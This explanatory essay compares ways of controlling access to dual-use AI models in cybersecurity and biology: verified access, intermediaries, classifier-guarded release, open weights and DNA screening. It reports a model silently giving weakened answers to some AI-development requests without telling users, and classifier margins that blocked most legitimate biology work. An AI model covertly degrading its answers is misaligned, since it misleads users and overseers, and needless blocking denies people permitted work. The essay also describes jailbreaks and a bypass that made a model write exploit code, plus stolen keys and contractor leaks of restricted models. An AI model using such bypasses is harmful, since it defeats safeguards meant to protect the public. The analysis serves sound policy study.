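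Money is another obstacle for such hospitals. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised Daybreak access over six months to local governments, operators of critical infrastructure, community banks and nonprofits. The subsidy lowers the price of the model, but the recipients still need people who can use it. According to Shao, Google's Fairwind Program also gives vetted defenders direct access, letting them use the Gemini 4 Argon model without its cyber guardrails.

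### Verified access in biology

The argument for direct access is probably strongest in biology, where a vaccine team that would distrust an intermediary's design could run the model itself and examine the evidence.

OpenAI offers such teams GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug discovery introduced in April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026). Companies can use it in approved research after a governance review, and OpenAI also takes requests from government and public-health teams. A related scheme, Rosalind Biodefense, sponsors access for developers building defences such as early outbreak detection. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* states that qualified applicants anywhere in the world may apply. OpenAI has also extended access to the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works to speed up vaccine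 development.

Biologists who don't need GPT-Rosalind can seek approval to use OpenAI's ordinary models for their research. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* makes the applicant's organisation responsible for much of the supervision. The organisation must have ways to report misconduct, controls against misuse by its own staff, and a named person who oversees access. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse, and OpenAI can suspend its access without a refund. Anthropic has a Life Sciences Verification Program, separate from its cyber scheme.

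Many biological AI tools come from university laboratories that have no department for checking customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, published a guide for these developers, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026). It sorts tools into four risk levels and sets different conditions for downloading a tool and for using it on the developer's servers.

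| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it on the developer's servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Learns from a wide range of protein or genome sequences, with no laboratory validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs versions of a common gene-therapy virus that evade existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to need it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
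| 4, high | Learns from the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new laboratory data on what their variants do | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to need it |

Hosting a tool on the developer's servers lowers the requirement by one step at every level above the first, because the developer keeps control of the tool. Carter and Butchello add that hosting widens access in practice, because many scientists lack the computers or programming skill to run a downloaded model.

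The checks become more personal as the risk rises. An institutional email address may be enough to show that someone is a legitimate user. To confirm an applicant's reason for access, the developer might hold a video call, inspect an identity document and look up the applicant's publications. To confirm a specific project, it would read the grant documents or contact another person at the institution. Companies that make DNA to order often also ask for a biosafety officer's signature when a customer orders a dangerous sequence.

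Several of the experts Carter and Butchello consulted worried about fairness, because tests of legitimacy tend to favour scientists at rich, long-established institutions over those at new or poorly funded ones, particularly in the Global South. One expert wanted a person to judge each application, because an automated check can't weigh an unusual but reasonable explanation. That would be fairer, but small laboratories would struggle to pay for it. Carter and Butchello recommend shared platforms that could vet users for many tools.

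Chatbots need finer rules, because one model can answer both a school biology question and a dangerous one. *BioTIER* contains 542 test prompts, written by 15 specialists with doctorates. Models should answer 144 of them for anyone, and another 149, on subjects such as general methods of engineering viruses, only for verified users who are researchers. They should refuse to answer the other 249 for anyone except, possibly, biosecurity experts who pass further checks. The team kept only prompts on which its reviewers agreed, so real questions will often be harder to sort.

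### Why the developer needs to know who is asking

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, explains why better filters can't settle requests in what the paper calls the grey zone, where the harm depends on who is asking and for what purpose. For example, a vaccine researcher needs to know which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. Someone who wants to build a virus that antibodies miss needs the same information, and can ask for it in exactly the same words.

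Today's safeguards are based on guesses about who a user is and what they intend, drawn from a conversation in which the user can lie. Strict safeguards therefore turn away vaccine researchers, while lenient ones let an attacker piece together a forbidden answer from the answers to several borderline questions.

Wybitul proposes a system that works in four steps:

1. With help from experts, the developer sorts sensitive knowledge into categories by subject and risk.
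2. It decides what proof each category requires. An identity check, which costs less than $2 per user, might do for moderate risks, and an existing biosafety certificate for high ones.
3. As the model produces an answer, a classifier works out which category the answer belongs to.
4. If the user lacks the right proof, the system refuses and explains how to get it. In doubtful cases it might answer but record more about the exchange.

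Verification fairly clearly helps with requests that a model already refuses. The vaccine researcher, who now has to accept the refusal, could instead prove who she is and get an answer. The case is harder for questions that models currently answer for everyone, because honest users would lose access without verification. Wybitul estimates that even a crude rule requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries. The burden would fall unevenly, since a virologist would run into the rule on her first day, but she would normally have to prove her identity only once.

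Wybitul describes the framework as a high-level proposal. The classifier in the third step can still make mistakes, and some countries have no equivalent of the certificates the framework relies on. A record that links users' names to their questions could expose what a company or a scientist is working on.

### Identity is easier to check than intent

The main objection is that these checks resolve only half of Wybitul's question, because they establish who is asking but not what that person will do with the answer. Wybitul partly accepts this and describes the cheaper identity checks mainly as a deterrent and a record for investigators after an incident. Anthropic bans any request with "stated malicious intent" at every tier, but a competent criminal will not disclose that intent.

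Reading a scientist's project plan, as Carter and Butchello suggest for the riskiest tools, comes closer to checking her purpose, but only when she applies. Supporters of direct access reply that developers don't have to rely on the first check, because they can limit the number of users, keep records and withdraw access later.

Seat limits help because a manager can know 25 people personally and because there are fewer accounts to steal. But the limits apply to each organisation separately, so if Anthropic approved 1,000 organisations for Red Team Access, as many as 75,000 people could use the model to develop exploits.

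Logging gives better evidence of intent because the developer can see what people do. If a hospital's account starts probing a bank, the developer doesn't have to guess at the owner's character. But the records have gaps. For example, Anthropic exempts some customers' internal work from data retention. OpenAI's Daybreak approval doesn't include such an exemption, and GPT-6 Cyber projects that have one must set up a separate system of safety checks.

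Revoking access works best against misuse that builds up over time, such as an employee slowly working through a list of targets. It can't take back an exploit that the employee has already copied. In biology, a single answer might be enough to do the damage, so vetting users before granting access matters more there.

Direct access also becomes similar to using an intermediary when seat limits are small. Suppose a bank with 50,000 employees has Specialized Access. At most 25 of them can prompt the model at that level, so the team that runs the mortgage system has to ask those 25 for a test and wait for their report. Anthropic encourages this arrangement by advising organisations to reserve Specialized Access for the small group whose work Red Team Access still blocks, and to give no special access to staff who do no security work.

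The bank's testers know its systems better than an outside firm would, and they can talk to the mortgage team during the test. They are also less independent of the people they serve. Anthropic's review rule for managed services doesn't cover reports that the bank's testers write for their colleagues. The regional hospital has only two part-time security staff, too few to form such a team.

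## The case for general release with built-in safeguards

People who never apply won't get verified access, and a managed service is available only to those who can pay. A regional hospital might get one or the other, but the volunteer who maintains a small program inside its record system may not have heard of either. Supporters of general release want strong models to be available to such people on the same terms as everyone else. The developer would block dangerous requests to the model, and other controls, such as screening DNA orders, would stop dangerous acts later.

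Stout (2026) makes an argument of this kind in *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer*, published in May by the International Center for Law and Economics, a US research centre. He starts from the premise that the capabilities that create a risk are also the tools for managing it. AI can now do across whole populations what used to take scarce human attention, so he concludes that defensive systems have to spread just as widely, first across firms and then to individuals. "Security scales through distribution, not centralized control," he writes, and a small set of licensed intermediaries would slow that spread.

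Stout's intermediaries are auditors with government licences to check whether AI systems meet safety goals. He worries that they would go easy on the companies that pay them, as credit-rating agencies did. That criticism mostly doesn't apply to a security firm that runs a model for a hospital, because the firm has a different job. His point about speed still applies, since every client would have to wait for one of a few firms. Despite his objections to intermediaries, Stout thinks identity checks for access to the most sensitive capabilities are at least worth considering, alongside clear rules against specific kinds of misuse.

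His argument works only if defenders gain more than attackers when both get the same tool. Security researchers have long believed that finding flaws and disclosing them responsibly helps defenders more, and Anthropic cites the US government as taking the same view. One fix to a program can protect every user who installs it.

Many organisations are slow to install security fixes. Jeff Williams, who founded the software-security organisation OWASP, said that AI is industrialising the discovery of flaws while "most organizations still remediate at human speed," according to Security Point Break's *Anthropic puts Mythos on a leash* (2026). Williams was describing the defenders' problem, not arguing for general release, and his remark could support either side. If repairs are the bottleneck, giving everyone a better flaw-finder may only lengthen the list of unrepaired flaws. But a general model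 can also write the repairs, and that ability is much easier to release to everyone than the ability to break into systems.

Mozilla's experience with the Firefox browser suggests that defenders can get ahead of attackers. Mozilla engineer Brian Grinstead said that each round of work with successive Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Even so, the newest model roughly doubled its predecessor's discovery figures, so plenty of bugs remained. Mozilla also has full-time engineers and used a restricted model, so its success is better evidence of how access helps capable defenders than of how it would help volunteers.

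### One model sold in two forms

Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the main working example of general release with safeguards. They are the same model, but only Fable 5 has the cyber safeguards. Fable 5's classifiers also covered distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one), according to Anthropic's June 2026 launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. Users saw a notice whenever the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead.

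General release with built-in safeguards is attractive because most work is unrelated to the dangerous subjects. The great majority of sessions involved no switch to the weaker model, and in those sessions Anthropic considered Fable 5's performance effectively the same as that of Mythos 5. An accountant or a programmer could get nearly all of the benefit without applying for access.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorted requests into four categories.

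| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, exploit development, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Listing publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that existing tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a precaution |
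| Benign | Fixing known flaws, installing patches, analysing logs, responding to break-ins | Allow |

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a safety margin. Any classifier that separates harmless from harmful requests will misjudge some borderline ones, so Anthropic set the threshold to let through only requests that looked very clearly safe. This stops more attacks but also produces more false positives. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the margin was much larger than in any earlier launch.

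Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with a safety margin that blocked almost all biology queries, because refining the classifier first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. One of its examples of legitimate research that looks dangerous is the development of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, for which scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash.

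### How well the blocks hold

People try to get round classifiers with jailbreaks, which are unusual ways of prompting a model that bypass its safeguards. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. Anthropic paid outsiders to look for one in Fable 5, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. Fable 5 also complied with none of the harmful requests another outside tester sent about planning attacks, developing exploits and evading defences, some of which drew on 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques.

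Those results are good but not conclusive. The second test used single requests, but an attacker can keep a conversation going. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first attempt. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant, and aims to make jailbreaks so slow and difficult that it finds the serious ones before criminals do.

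Amazon researchers found a lesser bypass within days of the launch. They got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one, which led to a brief federal restriction on the model. Anthropic then found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. The bypass had therefore given attackers little that they couldn't already get from other models.

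Although Anthropic considered the weakness minor, it trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags ordinary programmers' harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

### What Fable 5.1 opened up

Fable 5.1 followed in September 2026 and opened one more activity to all customers, which was looking for vulnerabilities in source code. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, it still passed penetration testing, exploit writing and the search for flaws in binaries (programs in the form that a computer runs) to weaker models. The company that wrote the hospital's record system could therefore check its own code with Fable 5.1, but the hospital, which probably has only the binary, could not.

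Anthropic has published several figures on how its blocks have changed.

| Release | Published change | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 update, August 2026 | About 85% fewer | Biology requests passed to a weaker model, in Anthropic's tests |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | About 60% fewer | Cyber interventions per session in Claude Code, compared with Fable 5's previous safeguards |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 60% fewer | Cyber blocks in early testing, compared with Fable 5.1 |
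| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 40% fewer | Biology blocks in the same testing |

The two cyber figures probably don't measure the same thing, because the first covers one product and the second covers three. If they did, blocks would have fallen to about a sixth of their earlier level.

Anthropic also says the September change cut false positives by 60 per cent, and acknowledges that part of the drop came from the new rule on finding vulnerabilities. If Fable 5 had blocked 100 requests, 40 of them from programmers looking for flaws in their own code, allowing that activity would remove 40 blocks even if the classifier were no better at telling a defender from an attacker. Programmers benefit either way, but the figure overstates how much more accurate the classifier became.

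The November reductions are more encouraging, because Anthropic says the safeguards on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on Fable 5.1. Fewer blocks with equally robust safeguards would mean that the classifiers are getting more precise. However, Pogorelec's report relies on Anthropic's word that the safeguards are equally robust and gives no test result.

Cybersecurity still seems to be the harder area to get right. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes a wider safety margin, adopted because the model was better at hacking, and says its safeguards were more likely to trigger than those on the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic's billing rules also suggest this. The company charges for some requests that it blocks before the model answers, but only in the categories where false positives are rarest. As of September, it listed biology, distillation and AI development, but not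 cybersecurity.

The blocks also affect people who have no interest in hacking. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 per cent. The two are the same model, so the safeguards probably account for most of the gap.

Professional biologists have gained the least. The August update helped people who wanted to understand a lab result or study for an exam, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. Anthropic concedes that this makes Fable 5 unusable for professional biology research and drug development, and it wants to serve those scientists through verified access. Anthropic's approach of general release with safeguards therefore depends on a second channel for the experts whose work most resembles an attacker's.

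### Letting people download the model

Open-weight release goes further, since nobody has to trust the developer's choice of what to restrict or its account of those restrictions. Part of the case for it is that anyone with the file can examine it and rerun a published test on exactly the same model years later, whereas a developer can change a hosted model overnight. Users of a hosted model may also not notice when its answers are restricted. Fortune (2026) reported that at launch Fable 5 gave deliberately weakened answers to some requests involving AI development work, without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03 per cent of traffic. The company disclosed the practice in its documentation, but a customer reading a poor answer could not have known the cause.

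An open model also has no gatekeeper who can withdraw it. When the federal restriction arrived in June, Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. A hospital that had built its defences around the model would have lost them.

An open model can also be used where vendors' services are unavailable. Some hospitals and power stations keep their most sensitive systems off the internet, and some countries aren't eligible for any vendor's service. Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to a set of US organisations. A somewhat weaker model on her own machine could be more useful to a defender elsewhere than a stronger one she can't use. She would still need enough computing power to run it, which many of the organisations this argument is meant to help don't have.

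One objection to all this is that a developer cannot take back a model's weights after releasing them. After the Amazon report, Anthropic installed a new classifier for every Fable 5 user in under three weeks. If people had already downloaded the model, the old copies would have stayed in circulation, and their owners could have removed any built-in refusals with further training. This objection is decisive for a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, because the developer would discover its mistake too late to act. It has much less force for a weaker model whose worst use is an attack that existing tools already make possible. It would therefore be sensible to require far stronger evidence of safety before a developer releases a model's weights than before it sells access to the same model.

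### Controlling the physical steps instead

Some people who worry about biological weapons would put the main barrier outside the model, because even with a model's advice, an attacker still has to obtain DNA, specialised equipment and controlled materials, then do difficult laboratory work. A government could require DNA manufacturers to screen their orders and customers, and leave biologists free to ask a model what they like.

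A big advantage of this approach over classifiers is that it works the same way whether the attacker used Fable, a downloaded model or a textbook. It also adds little burden for vaccine researchers, who already expect questions when they order dangerous sequences. Its effectiveness depends on the screening, and Microsoft's Paraphrase study found that AI-redesigned proteins have sometimes evaded it.

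It offers less protection against governments. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. A state with its own laboratories may be able to make its own DNA, in which case the model's advice could be the only input that an outsider controls.

Investigators have a chance to intervene if building a weapon takes weeks and requires several visible purchases. If the work ever becomes cheap, quick and possible in one room, they would need far more intrusive surveillance to catch it, and restricting the model might seem milder by comparison.

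Software attacks have no comparable step. An exploit is text, so an attacker can send it across the world without ordering anything. The nearest equivalent is to repair systems before the attacker reaches them, and Williams's complaint about the speed of repairs applies here too. Physical controls are therefore a reason to relax the limits on biology models, if screening is good enough, but not the limits on hacking.

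### The November 2026 pause

Anthropic's own conduct is a hard test of general release. On 9 November 2026, the company said in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* that strong safeguards made it possible to offer Fable to all users. Three weeks later, its chief executive disclosed that it had stopped releasing new frontier models to the public.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that whether people can misuse an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic's misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require." The company had paused general release until it could improve them, and had delayed some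 launches.

In a separate decision, Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. The delay leaves the current models on sale (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

Anthropic's pause on releasing its next model is fairly strong evidence that classifiers have not improved as fast as the models they guard, because Anthropic sells models and had a strong incentive to find its filters adequate. However, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company's shares rose about 7 per cent after the announcement, so the admission may have hurt the company less than it seems.

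It is much weaker evidence against the safeguards on Fable 5.2, which Anthropic kept selling. A model that is better at hacking is more dangerous behind the same filter, because each successful jailbreak is more useful to the person who finds it. A filter that is good enough for one model can therefore be inadequate for the next. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" but grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems.

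The pause also doesn't prove that the filters can't catch up. Amodei spoke of misuse classifiers in general, without specifying whether the problem was in cybersecurity or biology, or whether the filters were missing attacks or could catch them only by blocking too much legitimate work. The second question matters for the choice between general release and intermediaries. More training data might fix a filter that misses attacks. But if the only adequate filter also stops hospitals from testing their own systems, better engineering may not be enough, because, as Wybitul argued, the request doesn't show who is asking.

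Anthropic is relying on engineering. According to Nolan, it has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. Stout's argument, however, doesn't cover the strongest new models, which the public can't use.

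## Whether intermediaries reduce misuse

Anthropic's pause leaves verified direct access and intermediaries as the main routes to its strongest new models. Intermediaries might reduce misuse mainly by limiting the number of operators. No published figures show whether this works, but a hypothetical example can illustrate how large the reduction might be and what would cancel it.

### A rough calculation

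The expected harm from misuse in a year is roughly:

number of operators × yearly chance that an operator is malicious or compromised × chance of escaping notice × harm per case

A compromised operator is an honest one whose account or computer a criminal has taken over.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that 5,000 hospitals and similar organisations want to use a restricted model. Under verified direct access, each gives three staff members access, for a total of 15,000 operators. Alternatively, 20 security firms with 25 operators each do the work for all the organisations, for a total of 500 operators. In both groups, one operator in 5,000 starts misusing the model each year, and half of those who do are not caught.

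Direct access would then produce three bad operators a year, and the firms would produce one every ten years. Half would escape notice in each case, or 1.5 a year with direct access and one every twenty years with the firms. Intermediaries would therefore produce one-thirtieth as many bad operators, entirely because fewer people would have access.

That advantage would disappear if the firms' staff misused their access 30 times as often, or about one in 167 each year, which would be a very high rate for vetted professionals. But criminals choose their targets, and an account at a firm with 250 clients is worth more to them than an account at one hospital.

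Harm per case may differ too. A bad operator at either a hospital or a security firm can use the model against strangers. The one at the hospital can also exploit what he knows about his own hospital, while the one at the security firm may know the weak points of many clients. Suppose each case causes 10 units of harm to strangers and 1 unit to each organisation whose weak points the operator knows.

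| Arrangement | Organisations whose secrets each operator holds | Harm per unnoticed case | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 1 | 11 | 16.5 |
| Firms where two operators can open each client's file | 20 | 30 | 1.5 |
| Firms where every operator can open every file | 250 | 260 | 13 |
| Break-even for intermediaries | 320 | 330 | 16.5 |

The thirtyfold gain shrinks to elevenfold when firms keep clients' files apart, and almost disappears when every employee can open all of their firm's files. In the second case, intermediaries would do slightly worse than direct access if the same 500 people worked for 15 firms instead of 20.

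The break-even point is 30 + 29*R* clients per operator, where *R* is the harm to strangers divided by the harm to each client. Someone who worries mainly about attacks on strangers (a large *R*) should therefore prefer intermediaries even if they hold many secrets, while someone who worries mainly about clients' secrets (*R* near zero) should want each operator to see fewer than 30 clients' files. The table makes intermediaries look slightly better than they are, because a hospital's own staff know its weak points whether or not they can prompt a model.

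Criminals already exploit suppliers that hold many customers' data. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment. One of them broke into a software supplier and took data from about 200 of its customers. A breach of another supplier reached thousands of customer organisations. Neither supplier was a security firm, but a security firm that stored its clients' test reports together would give thieves the same chance to steal many clients' data in one breach.

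### How dangerous the finished work is

The calculation so far covers only operators. Outsiders can also steal an intermediary's finished work, or obtain it by lying, and the damage then depends on what the work contains.

An exploit is the most dangerous thing to lose, because a thief can use it without understanding it. A vulnerability report takes more skill to use, but attackers evidently value these reports. Many companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report flaws. According to Anthropic, one ShinyHunters affiliate appeared to collect bug-bounty submissions as reconnaissance for its attacks. The same attacker claimed to have earned bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that it also broke into and extorted.

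Patches also carry some risk. Anthropic says opportunistic criminals habitually race to exploit newly patched flaws before everyone has installed the fix. A patch is still by far the safest of the three for the organisation that receives it, because installing it fixes the flaw. A report stays dangerous until somebody acts on it, which might take months at a hospital with two part-time security staff.

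Turning a vulnerability report into an exploit is also getting easier. Anthropic found a group of Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who had set up Claude models to search for flaws in network equipment and write exploits around the clock. In one month, one workflow found more than a dozen possible zero-days, which are flaws unknown to the maker. The group used models that anyone can buy. An attacker with a similar set-up probably needs only a good description of a flaw to produce an exploit, so a firm now gains less by removing the exploit from a report but leaving the description in.

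Even so, a stolen account at one hospital causes 11 hypothetical units of harm, while a stolen report causes only 1 unless others run the same flawed software. Anthropic's assumption that sharing outputs is safer than giving access therefore looks right for most cybersecurity work, especially for patches.

Requesters who lie also add to the expected harm. Suppose the 5,000 organisations commission 20,000 jobs a year, one request in 5,000 is fraudulent, and the firms catch nine frauds in ten. On average, 0.4 fraudulent jobs a year would get through. If each caused 1 unit of harm, they would add only 0.4 units to the 1.5 from bad operators at well-run firms. If each caused 10 units, which might be closer to the truth for a dangerous biological design, they would add 4 units, so in biology checking requests may matter more than monitoring staff.

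### DNA companies as intermediaries

DNA synthesis companies, which make DNA to order, have been intermediaries of this kind for years. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* treats DNA synthesis as a critical control point.

*Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* describes two parts to the companies' checks. Software compares each order with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and staff review any close matches. The company also considers who the customer is, whether their institution is legitimate, and whether the stated research makes sense.

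For the Paraphrase study, published in *Science* in October 2025, researchers used freely available AI tools to design about 76,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, including ricin and botulinum toxin, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through the screening programs. The programs flagged nearly all of the original proteins but missed many of the variants, according to Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards*. One program caught only about 23 per cent of the variants, according to eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens*.

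Jake Beal, a co-author whose team makes one of the programs, had an even worse result with 10,000 variants of a single toxin. He recalled that they went through "like a hot knife through butter", and almost none were caught (The Tech, *Preventing the next bioweapon*, 2025).

*Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* gives a detection rate of 97 per cent for the repaired software, whereas eWeek gives an average of 72 per cent, probably because the two figures cover different sets of designs. The *Science* paper stressed the improvement in detecting variants that were more likely to keep the original protein's function, which matter most.

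The team worked only on computers, so nobody knows how many of the variants would have been toxic. A later laboratory study, which used harmless proteins as stand-ins, suggested that the design tools may not be able to change a protein enough for the repaired software to miss it while keeping the protein working.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026), in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, then tested four repaired programs on short stretches of DNA from the redesigned proteins. A US government framework asked companies to recognise dangerous stretches of 200 nucleotides (DNA letters), and of 50 by October 2026. Two of the programs worked well on stretches as short as about 50 nucleotides without further changes. The third missed too many dangerous stretches and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, though newer versions of both did better.

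The sample somewhat favoured the screening programs, because it included only designs that at least three of the four had already caught at full length. Wittmann and colleagues also expect this kind of screening to weaken as design tools improve, and report that no replacement is ready for use.

The episode shows both a weakness and a strength of intermediaries. Companies that relied on similar software unknowingly shared a similar blind spot. But because the software came from a small number of suppliers, researchers could approach them quietly to get it fixed, which they could not have done with thousands of separate laboratories. Microsoft says the partners worked confidentially on methods and repairs for ten months and held back publication until companies around the world had adopted the fix.

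Screening software helps only if a company uses it and acts on the result. Edison, Toner and Esvelt, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, tested companies in *Evaluating the robustness of current nucleic acid synthesis screening* (2024). They ordered fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, which killed tens of millions of people, from 38 suppliers, and 36 shipped the DNA. The companies broke no law, because the United States did not require them to screen orders and its controls covered the reconstructed virus, not isolated fragments. Much more work would also be needed to turn the fragments into a working virus. Still, this test is the most direct evidence available on whether intermediaries stop a dubious customer.

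Security firms could fail in the same way, because a fraudster needs to fool only one of them. If ten firms each caught 90 per cent of impostors, and their judgements were independent, a stranger who posed as the hospital and tried all ten would have about a 65 per cent chance of fooling at least one. Firms would need to tell one another, or the developer, whom they had turned away.

### When the insider is the threat

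*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* warns that insiders can bypass verification, authorisation and monitoring, the controls that make an intermediary worth having. The best-known suspected insider case is the anthrax attack of September and October 2001, when somebody posted letters containing spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill.

The FBI closed its investigation of the 2001 anthrax letters in 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had sent them and acted alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, so no court weighed the evidence.

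The FBI's case relied partly on a mixture of mutations that investigators found both in the spores from the letters and in a flask Ivins looked after. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed this genetic evidence in 2011 and found it consistent with the flask as the source but less conclusive than the government had claimed. The committee also said that science alone could not establish where the spores came from. The FBI replied that it had also relied on other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory.

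If the FBI was right, Ivins, a trusted member of a small, secure unit, did something very few outsiders could have done, and vetting didn't stop him. A panel of behavioural experts that studied his medical records reported in 2011 that his psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a security clearance if the Army had known about it. The National Academies' doubts make this weak evidence about Ivins himself, but the risk it illustrates is easier to establish from another case.

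Trenchant, a division of the US defence company L3Harris, develops hacking tools for the US government and its close allies. In October 2025 its former general manager pleaded guilty to stealing at least eight exploit components over about three years and selling them to a Russian broker. He helped run a small specialist unit, so limits on junior staff would have done little to prevent the thefts.

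Neither case shows that direct access is safer, because hospitals and banks also have dishonest employees, and more of them could reach the model if access were direct. But both cases undermine the assumption that each incident of misuse does the same harm when fewer people have access. Those who still have it may have more skill, better material and fewer colleagues able to spot what they are doing.

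### Pegasus and the vetted customer

Pegasus, spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group, can take over a phone and read its messages. Israel's defence ministry must license each export, and NSO says it sells only to vetted government agencies for use against terrorism and serious crime. In principle, this is stricter than any AI company's verified access, because both the state and the seller check the buyer.

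NSO's customers misused Pegasus anyway. In 2022, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, and the digital-rights organisation Access Now confirmed that somebody had used Pegasus on the phones of 35 journalists and members of civil society in El Salvador between mid-2020 and late 2021. Researchers have documented similar targeting of journalists and activists in other countries, including Mexico. In November 2021, the US Commerce Department put NSO on a trade blacklist, finding that the company had supplied spyware that foreign governments used against journalists, activists and others.

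The hypothetical calculation assumes that bad operators are rare individuals within honest organisations. With Pegasus, the danger was that a whole agency, properly identified and licensed, might want to spy on its critics, which no background check on its staff would have caught.

Pegasus is less clearly evidence against direct access in particular. WhatsApp sued NSO over a 2019 attack on about 1,400 of its users' devices. In court filings made public in 2024, WhatsApp cited testimony from NSO's staff to argue that a customer only had to enter a phone number and NSO's system did the rest. NSO says that only its customers operate the software. If WhatsApp is right, Pegasus was closer to a constrained product than to direct access, and customers could abuse it just by choosing the target.

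An intermediary that accepts its clients' targets without question would therefore prevent very little misuse. For the regional hospital, the important step is that the security firm checks that the hospital runs the record system. The firm would need to check more carefully if a government client asked it to test a telephone network that the client claims as its own.

### What has happened with restricted AI models

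The main reported breach of a restricted AI model came through a contractor. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. SiliconANGLE (2026) adds that screenshots and a live demonstration supported the account, and that one member of the group worked for an outside contractor.

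Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems. It said it had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier's systems or affected its own. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks. The report is credible, but no harm has been confirmed.

David Lindner, the security chief of the company Contrast Security, thought such a leak almost inevitable. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), he estimated that thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access. That supports the case for fewer operators. But the reported route ran through a contractor, whose staff a count of approved customers' seats would miss. Security firms that serve clients have contractors and suppliers of their own. (Lindner also inferred that China must already have the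 model, for which he offered no evidence.)

Criminals are trying to get access to AI models through other companies. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking group that broke into an AI supplier's system for testing models and stole its access keys. The group then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. It tried more than a dozen approaches, and all failed. In a separate case, a lone activist ran a hacking campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. Compromised accounts, which vetting does nothing to prevent, may turn out to be a bigger problem than malicious employees.

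Anthropic's record for the restricted models is encouraging so far. Only one of the misuse cases it described from December 2025 to August 2026 involved Mythos or Fable models, and that was a case of distillation. However, its report covers only notable cases, few organisations had access to Mythos for most of that period, and the public had access to Fable only from June. Most of the programmes that let firms serve clients had barely begun, so the record can't show whether those firms are safer than direct users.

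*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The share rated medium-risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of that period to 56 per cent in the second, although better detection may explain part of the rise. These figures for ordinary models cannot be turned into a rate of misuse, because the paper covers only accounts with enough detail to study and does not give the total number of users.

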